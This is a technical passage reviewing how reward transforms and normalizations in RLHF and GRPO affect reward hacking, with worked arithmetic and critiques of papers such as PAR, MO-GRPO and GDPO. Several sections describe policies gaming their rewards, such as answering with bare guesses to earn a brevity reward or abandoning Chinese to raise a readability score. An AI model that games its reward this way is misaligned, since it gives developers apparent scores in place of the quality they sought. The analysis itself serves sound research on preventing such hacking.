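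The assumption requires only that, for a given response, knowing the helpfulness judgment doesn't help predict the harmlessness judgment. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across responses.

Half the annotators judging an answer about medication doses might imagine a nurse asking and find it both helpful and harmless. The other half might imagine a distressed teenager and find it neither. Each property then has a probability of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 for both together, but the true figure is 0.5.

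An answer might only hint at a dangerous procedure. Half the annotators can follow the hints and call it helpful but harmful, and the rest call it harmless but useless. The formula again gives 0.25, although no annotator finds the answer both helpful and harmless. Separate reward models can't distinguish the two cases, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because each gives only the probability for its own property. A developer would need to ask the same annotators about both properties.

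The independence assumption matters much less for responses that do well on everything. However the two rewards are related, the probability of being good on both is at least $p_1+p_2-1$ and at most the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. This probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 for Wang and colleagues' balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the balanced one should be favored by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 at $\beta=1$.

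### The helpful-and-harmless experiments

Wang and colleagues reused the SFT model and the two reward models from their single-reward tests. Besides PPO, they tried best-of-$k$ sampling, which draws $k$ responses from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest combined reward, for $k$ up to 191. Best-of-$k$ involves no training, so any difference in results comes from the reward, not the optimizer. It also stays close to the SFT model, with a divergence of at most about 4.3 nats at $k=191$.

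Wang and colleagues used $w\,r_{\text{help}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{harm}}$ as the baseline and tried values of $w$ from 0.1 to 0.9. For the comparison, they used the best values, which were 0.5 for best-of-$k$ and 0.6 for PPO.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* adds the transformed helpfulness and harmlessness rewards without weights and uses their reference values to set priorities. With a lower reference, a property reaches the flat part of its reward curve sooner, and the policy then gains more from improving the other property. The best-of-$k$ experiments used the SFT median as the reference for both properties. The PPO experiments raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best baseline also leaned toward helpfulness.

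Adjusting references can only partly substitute for adjusting weights. When a response scores well above the reference, raising the reference by 0.7 points doubles the incentive to improve, just as doubling the weight would. The same change has almost no effect when the response scores far below the reference, so a developer can't use references to prioritize one of two properties when a response does badly on both.

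A response won if T5-XXL, the larger evaluator, scored it above the SFT median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum in both best-of-$k$ and PPO. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead in best-of-$k$, and in PPO at low divergence, mainly to the "and" effect, since a policy that close to the SFT model has little room to hack its reward. At high divergence, the raw-sum policies deteriorated as reward hacking increased, and the lead grew much larger. Responses from the raw sum also tended to have one high score and one low one, while those from the transformed sum had more balanced scores.

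Mismatched scales probably don't explain the result. Whitening with fixed statistics would only have set one ratio between the two weights, and the sweep covered ratios from 1:9 to 9:1. But the definition of a win is close to what the transform rewards, especially with median references. A judge of overall quality would have been a better test of whether the balance justifies the loss on either property alone.

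### GRPO and the reward with the largest variance

With several rewards, GRPO normally adds them first and then normalizes the total within each group of responses, which doesn't correct for differences in scale between the rewards. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward.

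Their method, also called MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward within the group and then adds the results:

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

Both correlations become 0.71.

The MO-GRPO paper tests the method on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After GRPO training to translate English into Chinese, a Llama 3B model did not write Chinese in 68.7% of its outputs, which raised its readability score. The rate was 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, didn't help (70.7%). Adding a penalty for non-Chinese text cut GRPO's rate to 1.2%.

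Using fixed statistics worked nearly as well as normalizing in every group. On translation into Japanese, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation beforehand, kept them fixed, and again saw no reward hacking. They conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing in every group, though fixed values can scale rewards poorly when the statistics differ between kinds of text.

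Giving rewards equal influence can also leave the model almost unchanged when they conflict. In an instruction-following test, a learned reward that favors long answers conflicted with a reward for matching a reference length. With MO-GRPO, a Qwen model's learned reward went from 5.55 before training to 5.51, while GRPO raised it to 5.81 but made the length score worse. Ichihara and colleagues think the model should stay near its starting point when two equally important rewards conflict. A developer who considers one reward more important would have to add weights.

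### Differences that disappear in the sum

*GDPO* uses the same per-reward normalization, then normalizes the summed advantages across the whole batch so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. It argues that normalizing the total reward, as GRPO does, can erase differences between groups. Suppose each group has two responses, scored by two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. With separate normalization, the second group gets −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, because its better response scores higher on both rewards.

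Another of *GDPO*'s examples is wrong when the two rewards are weighted equally. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are zero. The paper states that normalizing the rewards separately gives nonzero advantages, but the normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO gives the same advantage to any two reward combinations with the same weighted sum, if the rest of the group is unchanged. Whether this loses useful information depends on what the weights mean. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, point out that if the developer wants to maximize the weighted sum of raw rewards, adding the rewards before normalizing is correct. Normalizing first changes the weight on reward $k$ for each prompt $x$ from $w_k$ to $w_k/\sigma_k(x)$.

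In *GDPO*'s own tests, separate normalization usually did better than GRPO. In the tool-calling test described earlier, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. On the AIME mathematics competition, a 1.5B DeepSeek model scored 29.4% with separate normalization and 23.1% with GRPO, and fewer of its responses exceeded the length limit with separate normalization. With three rewards for coding, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but separate normalization produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

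Comparisons by other groups are less favorable to GDPO. Olaleye and colleagues trained the same size of Qwen model to call tools and measured accuracy on held-out prompts. With three rewards, GDPO scored 0.446 and GRPO scored 0.397. With two or four rewards, GRPO matched or slightly beat GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) combined seven rewards for coding and averaged results over four benchmarks. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other for models from 0.5B to 3B parameters, but GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7B.

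### What per-reward normalization can distort

As with a single reward, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies differences that hardly matter. In Olaleye and colleagues' setup, the length reward for any response that passed the accuracy check was between 0.61 and about 0.76. When all four responses in a group passed, GDPO rescaled these small differences to the same spread as any other reward. This is less of a problem for rewards of 0 or 1, because their standard deviation in groups of four is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless it is zero.

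A reward that rarely varies within a group has the opposite problem. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a reward's contribution to the batch, measured by squared advantages, is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. A reward that varies in every group still contributes ten times as much as one that varies in a tenth of them.

Adding correlated rewards counts what they share more than once, as happens when a sum of log-sigmoids includes two reward models for the same property. Olaleye and colleagues tried to correct this by decorrelating the normalized rewards before adding them. They call this whitening, in a stronger sense than the one used so far. With two rewards weighted $a>b>0$, the smaller weight becomes negative if their correlation exceeds $2ab/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run where the correlation began near 0.98,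 the weights became 2.94 and −2.01, and the policy unlearned the answer format, with the format reward falling from 0.67 to 0.13.

Normalizing each reward separately can also undo the logical "and" that comes from summing log-sigmoids. Suppose response A has centered rewards of −1 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, and response B has 1 and 4. The raw sums tie at 5, but the sums of log-sigmoids are −1.32 for A and −0.33 for B, so B scores well above A. If the developer normalizes the two transformed rewards separately in this group of two, each response scores higher on one property by the same amount, so both advantages are zero. To keep the "and", the developer has to add the transformed rewards before normalizing within the group.

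### When one reward is much easier to earn

Putting two rewards on a common scale doesn't make them equally hard to get. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
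| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of the two | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Each normalized in the group, then added | 21.7% | 9 |
| The smaller of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Most of the combined rewards taught the model to write only a guess. Giving the reward for short responses a small weight fails partly because of GRPO's normalization. If none of the eight responses in a group is correct and four are short, the short ones get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. Their advantages are 1 and −1, the same as they would be with a weight of 1.

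Taking the smaller of the two rewards also failed, even though it rewards only answers that are both short and correct. Guesses were short and correct 20.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% for answers from the model trained on correctness alone. The policy probably settled on guessing before it learned to write short solutions.

The log-sigmoid wouldn't have helped either. A reward of 0 or 1 still takes only two values after the transform, so if the rewards share the same reference value, the sum of log-sigmoids is a linear function of the plain sum and GRPO's advantages are identical. Even with continuous scores, the sum of log-sigmoids gives the same incentive to improve one property whether or not the response is good on the other.

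In the last row of the table, a short response earns more only if it is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. *GDPO* tested a similar condition on a 7B model. Halving the weight on length had barely changed how often responses ran too long. Counting length only for correct answers had a larger effect, raising accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

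With learned reward models, "only if correct" becomes "only if the score passes a threshold", which again requires a reference value for each prompt.

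## How do the plain sigmoid and other bounded transforms differ?

The log-sigmoid has a ceiling but no floor. Fu and colleagues apply the sigmoid without the logarithm, which gives the reward both, and call the method Preference As Reward (PAR):

$$u(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(m)})\bigr).$$

The $M$ reference responses (ten by default) are sampled from the SFT model for the same prompt. If a response scores 2 and three references score 0, 1 and 2, the terms are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and the reward is their mean, 0.70. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to that reference, so the PAR reward is the response's predicted win rate against the SFT model.

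### Preference probability as the objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give an objective that has both PAR and the raw reward as special cases. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that competing responses come from, and let $\Psi$ be any non-decreasing function. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\bigl[\Psi\bigl(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\bigr)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}).$$

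If the Bradley-Terry model holds and $\Psi$ is the logit, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, then $\Psi(P)$ equals $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives the raw score minus a constant for the prompt, which is ordinary RLHF. If $\Psi$ is the identity, the reward is the probability of beating a response drawn from $\mu$, which is what PAR estimates. The log-sigmoid transform corresponds to $\Psi(q)=\log q$, with one fixed reference in place of $\mu$.

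The table shows how much each reward rises when the preference probability rises by one percentage point.

| Change in preference probability | Logit (raw score) | Logarithm (log-sigmoid) | Identity (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.01 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Azar and colleagues object to training on the raw scores in the first column. A policy trained on them gains about 18 times as much from moving a response from 98% to 99% as from 50% to 51%, and few users would value the improvements that way.

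They also show that the logit can make the KL penalty ineffective. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces the other response, whatever the value of $\beta$. Most pairs in preference data have only one label, so their preferences look unanimous.

With a bounded $\Psi$, the penalty still constrains the policy. Suppose $\mu$ consists of the same two responses in equal shares, and a response has a 50% chance of beating a copy of itself. If $\Psi$ is the identity, the winner gets a reward of 0.75 and the loser 0.25, so at $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the winner by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. This factor is large but finite, and the developer can reduce it by raising $\beta$.

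Azar and colleagues concede that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem than the theory suggests, because real reward models underfit and their reward gaps stay finite. They mainly criticize methods that train the policy on comparisons without a reward model. They describe reinforcement learning on the preference probability as the standard way to optimize the identity case, but they consider it resource-intensive and derive a direct loss, IPO, instead. PAR does use reinforcement learning on the preference probability, so it depends on the reward model's accuracy and the Bradley-Terry assumption, while IPO depends on neither.

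The competing responses can come from a model other than the SFT model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes the identity case with separate distributions for the comparisons and the KL penalty, and both affect the optimal policy. If a developer using PAR took references from a model that scores two points higher than the SFT model, a response that beats a typical SFT response 73% of the time would beat the new reference only 27% of the time.

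### Where the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid part ways

For a single reference, the slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which never exceeds 1/4. The effective KL coefficient is therefore

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(z)=\frac{\beta}{\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))}=\beta\,(2+e^{z}+e^{-z})\;\ge\;4\beta.$$

At $\beta=0.05$ it is 0.20 at the reference, 0.25 one point away on either side, and 1.1 three points away.

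The log-sigmoid has slope $1-\sigma(z)$ and the sigmoid has slope $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $\sigma(z)$ is the probability of beating the reference. Well above the reference, $\sigma(z)$ is close to 1 and the two transforms are nearly interchangeable. With the human-written Reddit summary as the reference, PAR, which uses the sigmoid, gives the two model-written summaries rewards of 0.989 and 0.953. They differ by 0.036, compared with 0.037 under the log-sigmoid.

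The sigmoid and log-sigmoid differ greatly below the reference. For a response five points below it, the effective coefficient at $\beta=0.05$ is 7.5 with the sigmoid and 0.05 with the log-sigmoid. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt start that low, the policy would learn almost nothing from PAR on that prompt. Fu and colleagues largely avoid this by taking references from the model the policy starts from, so that a typical response begins near $z=0$, where the sigmoid is steepest. A developer who wants a demanding reference, such as the 85th percentile or an expert's answer, is safer with the log-sigmoid.

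The log-sigmoid is also the better choice when occasional terrible answers matter more than the average. A policy that beats the reference with probability 0.99 on half its attempts and 0.01 on the rest has an average PAR of 0.5, the same as a policy that always has an even chance. Its average log-sigmoid reward is −2.31, compared with −0.69 for the other policy. The same problem arises when a developer adds sigmoid rewards for two properties. A response with probabilities of 0.99 for one property and 0.01 for the other gets the same total as a response with 0.5 for both.

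The sigmoid suits a developer who cares about the overall win rate, or who doesn't trust the reward model's very low scores. A garbled response 15 points below the reference gets a reward near 0 instead of −15, so it can't dominate the value model's squared error.

### Tests of the two design principles

Fu and colleagues base PAR on two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first, then level off. They tested both by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policy's responses with the SFT model's, judging each pair in both orders.

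For the first principle, they trained for two passes through the data and varied the limits on the reward. One limit was a ceiling $c$ on the raw score, which replaced $r$ with $\min(r,c)$. Lowering $c$ raised the win rate and reduced the reward model's score, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

The ceiling is the more direct test, because it leaves rewards below $c$ unchanged. The KL result shows that weaker optimization helped, which doesn't require a bounded reward. It also suggests that some of PAR's advantage over the raw reward at the same nominal $\beta$ may come from a larger effective KL coefficient. With the default coefficient of 0.005, PAR's effective coefficient is 0.02 at the reference and 0.1 about 2.9 points above it.

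For the second principle, they compared several S-shaped curves, including the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. Both of these worked better with centering. The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled sigmoid, $\tanh(z)=2\sigma(2z)-1$, and its slope at the reference is 1, four times the sigmoid's. At a fixed $\beta$ it therefore starts with a quarter of PAR's effective KL coefficient, so the two curves differ in penalty strength as well as shape when they are compared.

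The most informative curve in the set is $\sigma(3(z-3))$, which has the same range as PAR but rises later. Its slope is 0.0004 at the reference and peaks three points higher, where PAR has almost levelled off. The policy trained on it had a lower win rate early in training and hacked the reward later. Bounding the reward therefore did not prevent hacking when the incentive to raise the score was strongest at very high scores.

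Fu and colleagues also varied the number of references. One worked about as well as ten, while using none was clearly worse. In the identity case, the average of $\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over random references is exactly the predicted win rate, so a single reference gives the right reward on average, with added noise. This may explain why one was enough. With the log-sigmoid, the average over random references isn't the logarithm of the win rate. The test set had at most 256 prompts, so a difference of two or three points between one reference and ten could have gone unnoticed.

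### What the theorems establish

The paper offers two theorems in support of PAR. The first concerns the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards that the value model has to predict. If every token's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma<1$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[G_t]\le\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Fu and colleagues ran PPO with $\gamma=1$, where the right-hand side is infinite, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

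A simpler argument for a smaller value loss is that the sigmoid limits the reward's variance. Apart from the KL terms, the only reward arrives at the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 1/4. But the same bound holds for any reward with that range, including a min-max-scaled one, so it gives no reason to prefer the sigmoid. A smaller value loss is also not an improvement in itself. Dividing every reward by 10 divides the squared error by 100 without making the predictions any better relative to the rewards.

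In the second theorem, an annotator prefers the response to the reference with probability $\sigma(z)$, and the reward is 1 if they prefer it and 0 otherwise. Among all rewards whose mean is $\sigma(z)$ for every response, a reward of exactly $\sigma(z)$ gives the policy gradient the lowest variance. For a response at $z=1.52$, this means giving a reward of 0.82 every time instead of giving 1 with probability 0.82 and 0 otherwise.

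That is correct, but it only means that replacing a coin flip with its average removes the noise of the flip. The same proof works for any other target. The raw score and the log-sigmoid, for example, each have the lowest variance among the rewards that average to them. The theorem therefore cannot rank these targets against each other. It also excludes rewards whose mean is not $\sigma(z)$, such as $\sigma(z)-0.5$, which has the same expected gradient as $\sigma(z)$ and usually a lower variance.

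### How tightly a range of 1 restricts the policy

By the earlier bound, a reward with a range of 1 allows a divergence of up to 200 nats at $\beta=0.005$. For PAR the limit is 100 nats, because the SFT model's average win rate against itself is 0.5. Both limits are above the 50 and 85 nats that Huang and colleagues measured in their badly over-optimized runs.

The optimal policy usually stops far short of that limit. If the SFT model's scores on a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, it stops at about 10 nats. As with the log-sigmoid, protection against an exploit depends on how well the policy's honest responses score. At $\beta=0.005$, the optimal policy can multiply the odds of an exploit over an honest response by up to $e^{100}$ if the honest response scores the same as the reference, but by at most about 13,000 if it scores three points above the reference.

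### Clipping and min-max scaling

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with two other bounded rewards, which use running statistics of the scores instead of reference responses:

$$u_{\mathrm{clip}}=\mathrm{clip}(r,\;m-s,\;m+s),\qquad u_{\mathrm{minmax}}=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}.$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores so far.

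Clipping doesn't change scores in the middle of the scale, but it gives all scores above $m+s$ the same value. The ceiling rises with the running mean, as in the version Zheng and colleagues tested, so clipping slows the rise in the policy's scores without stopping it.

Min-max scaling is linear, so it doesn't flatten high scores. For the optimal policy, it is equivalent to multiplying the KL coefficient $\beta$ by the range of the scores. The 6.9B reward model of Huang and colleagues had average extremes of −3.0 and 11.8, which would turn a nominal $\beta$ of 0.005 into 0.074. Whitening the same scores would raise it only to 0.0096. Any reduction in reward hacking from min-max scaling may therefore come from the larger KL coefficient.

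That coefficient depends on the most extreme scores, which are the least reliable. One garbled response scoring −15 would widen the range to 26.8 and raise the coefficient to 0.13 for the rest of training. A hacked response with a record high score also widens the range. This strengthens the penalty but does not change the hacked response's relative lead over the others.

### Contrastive rewards

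Contrastive rewards have a similar name and use similar references, but they are unbounded. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample $k$ responses per prompt from the SFT model before training and subtract their average score:

$$u(x,y)=r(x,y)-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(j)}).$$

This is PAR without the sigmoid. It removes $C(x)$ but doesn't compress the upper tail, so a response that gains ten points by exploiting the reward model keeps all ten.

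Shen and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes training less sensitive to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. They analyze a reward of 0 or 1 that is wrong with probability $c_0$ on bad responses and $c_1$ on good ones, and find that these errors multiply the expected contrastive reward by $1-c_0-c_1$. But the errors scale the expected gap between a good and a bad response by the same factor without any subtraction. Since the subtracted baseline depends only on the prompt, it doesn't change the optimal policy, so any benefit has to come from how training proceeds.

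Using more references makes the contrastive reward less noisy. If scores within a prompt have variance $s^2$, the contrastive reward with $k$ references has variance $s^2(1+1/k)$, which is $2s^2$ with one reference and $1.2s^2$ with five. In the human-assisted evaluation, going from one reference to five raised the method's lead over ordinary PPO from 2.9 to 18.5 points on helpfulness, but only from 15.7 to 17.7 on harmlessness. With about 100 prompts per task, each lead has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points, so these results are compatible with a modest benefit from more references and don't clearly contradict the finding that PAR needs only one.

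The study also ran into the drifting KL coefficient that running statistics cause. Dividing by the running standard deviation held back learning, because the standard deviation kept growing and the rewards kept shrinking. Shen and colleagues removed the division and multiplied the contrastive reward by

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{running mean of the raw reward}}{\text{running mean of the contrastive reward}}.$$

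As written, this brings back the arbitrary zero that the subtraction removed. Suppose the policy's average is one point above its references. If the raw scores average 5, $\lambda$ is 5 and the effective KL coefficient is $\beta/5$. If an offset in the same reward model made them average −2, $\lambda$ would be −2, and training would favor the worst responses. The denominator of $\lambda$ also starts near zero, because the policy starts as the SFT model. A constant multiplier would avoid both problems.

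### Ranks among the SFT model's responses

A response's rank among the SFT model's responses, whose logarithm appeared earlier as a reward, can also be the reward itself. Balashankar and colleagues call it the calibrated reward:

$$u(x,y)=P\bigl(r(x,y)>r(x,y')\bigr)+\tfrac12P\bigl(r(x,y)=r(x,y')\bigr),\qquad y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x).$$

This is another identity case of Azar and colleagues' objective, in which the reward model replaces an annotator who always picks the higher-scoring response. PAR becomes this case if the developer multiplies all the scores by a very large number, because the sigmoid then becomes a step from 0 to 1.

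Ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores, which is a disadvantage when all responses to a prompt are about equally good. Suppose the SFT model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. A response one standard deviation above the median has a rank of 0.84 and a PAR of about 0.525. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy multiplies its odds over a median response by about 900 with ranks and by 1.6 with PAR, although the reward model predicts that people would barely notice the difference.

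In exchange, ranks restrict the upper tail more firmly than any other transform here. The ranks of SFT responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is the same for every prompt, and

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}\;\lesssim\;\frac1\beta.$$

At $\beta=0.005$, no response becomes more than about 200 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. An exploit that the SFT model writes once in a million responses would appear at most once in 5,000, however high it scores. The policy concentrates on roughly the top 0.5% of SFT responses, at a divergence of about 4.3 nats. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the known value of $Z(x)$ to train the policy by regression on individual responses rather than pairs.

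Balashankar and colleagues trained policies with PPO on this reward at several KL coefficients. At a given divergence, these policies had higher win rates than the baselines on helpfulness and harmlessness and about equal win rates on summarization. Since they compared the methods across a range of divergences, a larger effective KL coefficient can't explain the gains. Scoring 100 SFT responses per prompt took about 29% of the total training time.

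Their separate test of reward hacking is harder to interpret. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, then moved it to the worse responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. But the paper proves that calibration preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, so calibration with exact ranks could not have changed which response in a pair scored higher. The difference must have another cause, such as ties in the estimated ranks or separate training of the calibrated model.

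The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related method that compares each response with others in the same group, to reduce sensitivity to calibration errors. If the group is sampled from the current policy, the responses used for comparison improve as the policy does. The reward then stays bounded but never levels off, and a policy that has learned an exploit can keep gaining reward by producing responses that use it more than the others in the group.

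### A threshold for each prompt

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward between 0 and $B$ would give the resulting policy the highest average score at a fixed $\beta$. They prove that the answer is a step:

$$u(x,y)=\begin{cases}B&\text{if } r(x,y)>m^*(x),\\ 0&\text{if } r(x,y)<m^*(x).\end{cases}$$

The threshold $m^*(x)$ equals the average score of the policy that this reward produces. A developer can estimate it by sampling SFT responses and searching for the threshold that equals the resulting policy's average score. Suppose four equally likely responses score −1, 0, 1 and 2, and $e^{B/\beta}=9$. With any threshold between 1 and 2, the policy gives the best response nine times the weight of each of the others. Its average score is $(-1+0+1+9\times2)/12=1.5$, so the threshold is 1.5. Min-max scaling over the same range would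 give an average of only 1.30.

The step treats all responses above the threshold alike, so an exploit gets no more reward than a good honest answer. At the threshold, a difference of 0.01 points can move the reward across its whole range. Wang, Lin and colleagues recognize that the exact optimum can be too restrictive and relax it in practice. They also warn that capping the reward isn't enough, because the shape of the reward below the cap determines how well the policy uses the room it has.

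The step's advantage depends on holding $\beta$ and $B$ fixed. In the example, the step's policy diverges from the SFT model by 0.55 nats, twice as far as with min-max scaling. Training on the raw score with a smaller $\beta$ gives an average score of 1.59 at the same divergence. In general, no transform can achieve a higher average raw score at a given divergence than the raw score itself, which follows from the definition of the training objective. A transform can do better only if the raw score misrepresents quality, and the theorem assumes that it does not.

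Their main experiments steer a fixed model while it generates text, without reinforcement learning. On average across the settings, GPT-4 judged the method's responses at least as good as each baseline's more than 66% of the time. That figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods that tied on a third of prompts would each score 67% against the other.

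## Which transforms reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Most of the experiments described so far compare one transform with the raw reward. Fu and colleagues compared nine rewards, including PAR, under the same training setup. After one pass through the data, five of them had ruined the policy.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO at $\beta=0.005$, once on UltraFeedback and once on about 43,000 helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dialogue dataset. The reward model agreed with the labels on about 70% of test pairs. Before any transform, the code subtracted 0.01 points from the score for every token beyond 300. They tuned the settings so that the reward model's score kept growing during training, which is a good way to provoke reward hacking, but developers may not train this way.

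Three of the runs changed the reward model instead of transforming its score. One averaged the weights of five reward models. Another gave the reward model a separate output for length and discarded that output during policy training. The third used Dai and colleagues' penalty on squared scores.

The table gives the UltraFeedback results. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's answers with the SFT model's, so a length-controlled win rate of 50% means no change from the SFT model. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 scored answers from 0 to 10.

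| Reward | AlpacaEval, end of training | MT-Bench, end of training | AlpacaEval, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 50.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 69.4% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 69.0% |
| Weight-averaged reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 | 70.0% |
| LSC | 47.6% | 4.82 | 72.2% |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 | 70.5% |
| Running whitening | 0.0% | 1.51 | 69.9% |
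| Clipping | 0.0% | 1.26 | 70.6% |
| Squared-score penalty | 0.0% | 1.45 | 69.4% |
| Separate length output | 0.0% | 1.36 | 69.0% |

By the end of training, the policy trained on raw rewards produced nonsense. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it wrote "fuse captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". Its failure on HH-RLHF was milder. When asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches instead. PAR kept a high win rate on that dataset too.

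PAR leads min-max scaling by 3.8 points, although the paper's abstract claims a lead of at least 5 points over every competitor. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this lead could be due to chance. The methods differed more clearly in a second pass through the data, when the win rate fell with min-max scaling and with the averaged reward models but held up with PAR.

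### The peak and the end of training

The last column of the table shows the results of stopping each run at its best checkpoint. Fu and colleagues saved ten checkpoints per run and picked the one with the highest win rate on at most 256 test prompts. On AlpacaEval, the nine selected checkpoints all scored between 69% and 72%. The one trained on the raw reward scored 70.5%, about the same as the one trained with PAR.

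PAR gave the developer more time to stop training, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, but it didn't produce a better policy. The differences between the peaks are small enough to be noise, and PAR's "best" checkpoint scored 1.4 points lower than its last one.

A longer window for stopping training is more useful to developers who have no reliable independent judge of quality, or too little budget to consult one often. They can't use the reward model's score to decide when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has started to fall. A developer with such a judge could have stopped the raw-reward run in time.

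*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already described the underlying pattern in 2022. It plotted the score of the large "gold" reward model against $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curves fitted

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ depending on the size of the proxy reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and then falls, while the proxy score continues to climb. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and decay for rewards based on written grading criteria, when it tests the policy outside its training domain.

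The 2022 study also found that a larger KL coefficient stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. A transform that does only this should leave the peak where it was, which is what the table shows. A transform that changed which responses the policy learned could move the whole curve. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this for LSC, whose win rates were higher than the raw reward's at every divergence. LSC also has the highest peak in the table, but the difference is too small to confirm their finding.

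### How much of the difference is the KL coefficient?

Fu and colleagues ran every method in the table at the same nominal $\beta$, so the methods trained under different effective KL coefficients. The clearest example is min-max scaling and running whitening. Both are affine, so neither flattens high scores, yet one policy finished at 67% and the other at zero. They differ mainly in scale. Whitening divides by the standard deviation, while min-max scaling divides by the range, which is about eight standard deviations for 33,000 normally distributed scores. Min-max scaling therefore penalizes drift about eight times as heavily relative to the reward.

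The next table gives the effective coefficient under other rewards for a response that scores three points above a typical SFT response. The scale of Fu and colleagues' scores isn't known, so the calculation uses the standard deviation (1.91) and range (14.8) of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model. For LSC it assumes a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt.

| Reward | Effective coefficient | AlpacaEval, end of training |
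|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.005 | 0.1% |
| Running whitening | 0.010 | 0.0% |
| LSC | 0.041 | 47.6% |
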